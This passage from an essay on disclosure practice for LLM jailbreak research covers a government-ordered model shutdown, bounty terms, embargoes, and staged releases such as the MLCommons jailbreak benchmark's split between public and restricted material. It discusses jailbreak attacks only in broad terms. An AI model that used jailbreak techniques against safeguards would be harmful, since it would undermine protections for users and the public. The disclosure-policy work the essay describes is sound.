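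In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the U.S. government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to that model and another. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow jailbreak, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon researchers had flagged the issue to officials. Anthropic later opened a reporting program for jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

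Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why Anthropic's program for hacking is so much more open than its program for biological and other weapons. That is plausible, but according to the Journal, the researchers had gone to officials, so the episode supports telling someone powerful more than it supports posting a working prompt.

The published studies don't support using either rule in every case. Kazdan's attack met all three conditions for a private window, and the companies gave permission quickly enough that the researchers didn't have to wait long. The framings in ADVERSA were already public, so a window would have protected almost nobody. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks gathered from online communities, reported the most serious ones to vendors within 48 hours and kept them out of its public documentation for 90 days. The quick notice was useful because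 a company may not follow every forum. The embargo was less useful because the people most likely to misuse the prompts could read them in the same communities where the researchers found them.

A researcher should nearly always tell the company, and should delay publication only when the delay would protect someone. But reporting through a bounty program can bind her to secrecy, so she should read the terms first and use an ordinary feedback channel if they are too strict. A company that knows her exact test questions can also train its model to pass them without fixing the wider problem, which is a reason to hold a few back.

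### Publishing the finding without the recipe

A staged release is an alternative to publishing everything or waiting. The researcher publishes a summary and gives the full record only to people who can repair the flaw or check the work. That restriction can last as long as the danger does, so a staged release suits flaws with no complete repair better than a fixed waiting period does.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a study done with Britain's AI Security Institute, combined a staged release with a short wait before publication. At least six weeks before publishing, the researchers told the two companies whose systems they had tested. Both companies reproduced the attack and were still working on defenses when the study came out. The paper describes the class of attack so that other companies can prepare, but leaves out the code, the attack text and much of the algorithm.

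*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) shows a more open approach. Its researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, and were still in discussions with them when they submitted the paper. They offer readers a database of prompt templates so that others can reproduce the results. The database makes the study easier to check, but it also gives attackers a nearly finished tool.

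The most detailed plan for a staged release comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic group that publishes AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with known kinds of jailbreak. On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team divided its material like this:

| Material | Public | Restricted |
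|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall grade for each model; results for each type of harm, pooled across models | Each model's results for each type of harm and attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact attacks, finished prompts and code |
| Automated judge | Scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, prompts and thresholds |
| Test records | — | Models' answers and human ratings |

Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They expect never to publish results for individual models on weapons of mass destruction, where a lack of specialized knowledge often stops attackers. They were equally cautious about child sexual exploitation, but they plan to publish results for each model in a later version because child-safety experts told them that organizations fighting such abuse could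 use them.

They also required a reported margin of error for such sensitive results, a condition that ordinary disclosure policies lack. A false report that one model readily helps with weapons could damage its developer and send attackers to the model. The first version couldn't meet this condition because each type of harm had only 24 starting prompts and the automated judge made more mistakes than the team considered acceptable.

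MLCommons' second reason for secrecy is that developers could train their models on published test prompts, which could raise the models' scores without making them safer. This reason will still apply even if the attacks stop being dangerous, so some of the material may never become public.

Restricted records are useful only if critics can get to them. *Unvalidated Trust* offers full transcripts to affected providers and peer reviewers, with a cryptographic commitment so they can confirm that everyone received the same unaltered files. Other researchers have no automatic right to see them. Owiredu-Ashley invites researchers to ask for the withheld prompts, so one person decides whom to trust. Maple and colleagues promise controlled access to authorized auditors and trusted researchers, and one MLCommons member organization has already reviewed the attack code. But members have a stake in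 the benchmark's reputation, and an outsider who suspects that the scores are wrong would have to ask MLCommons for the evidence needed to challenge them.
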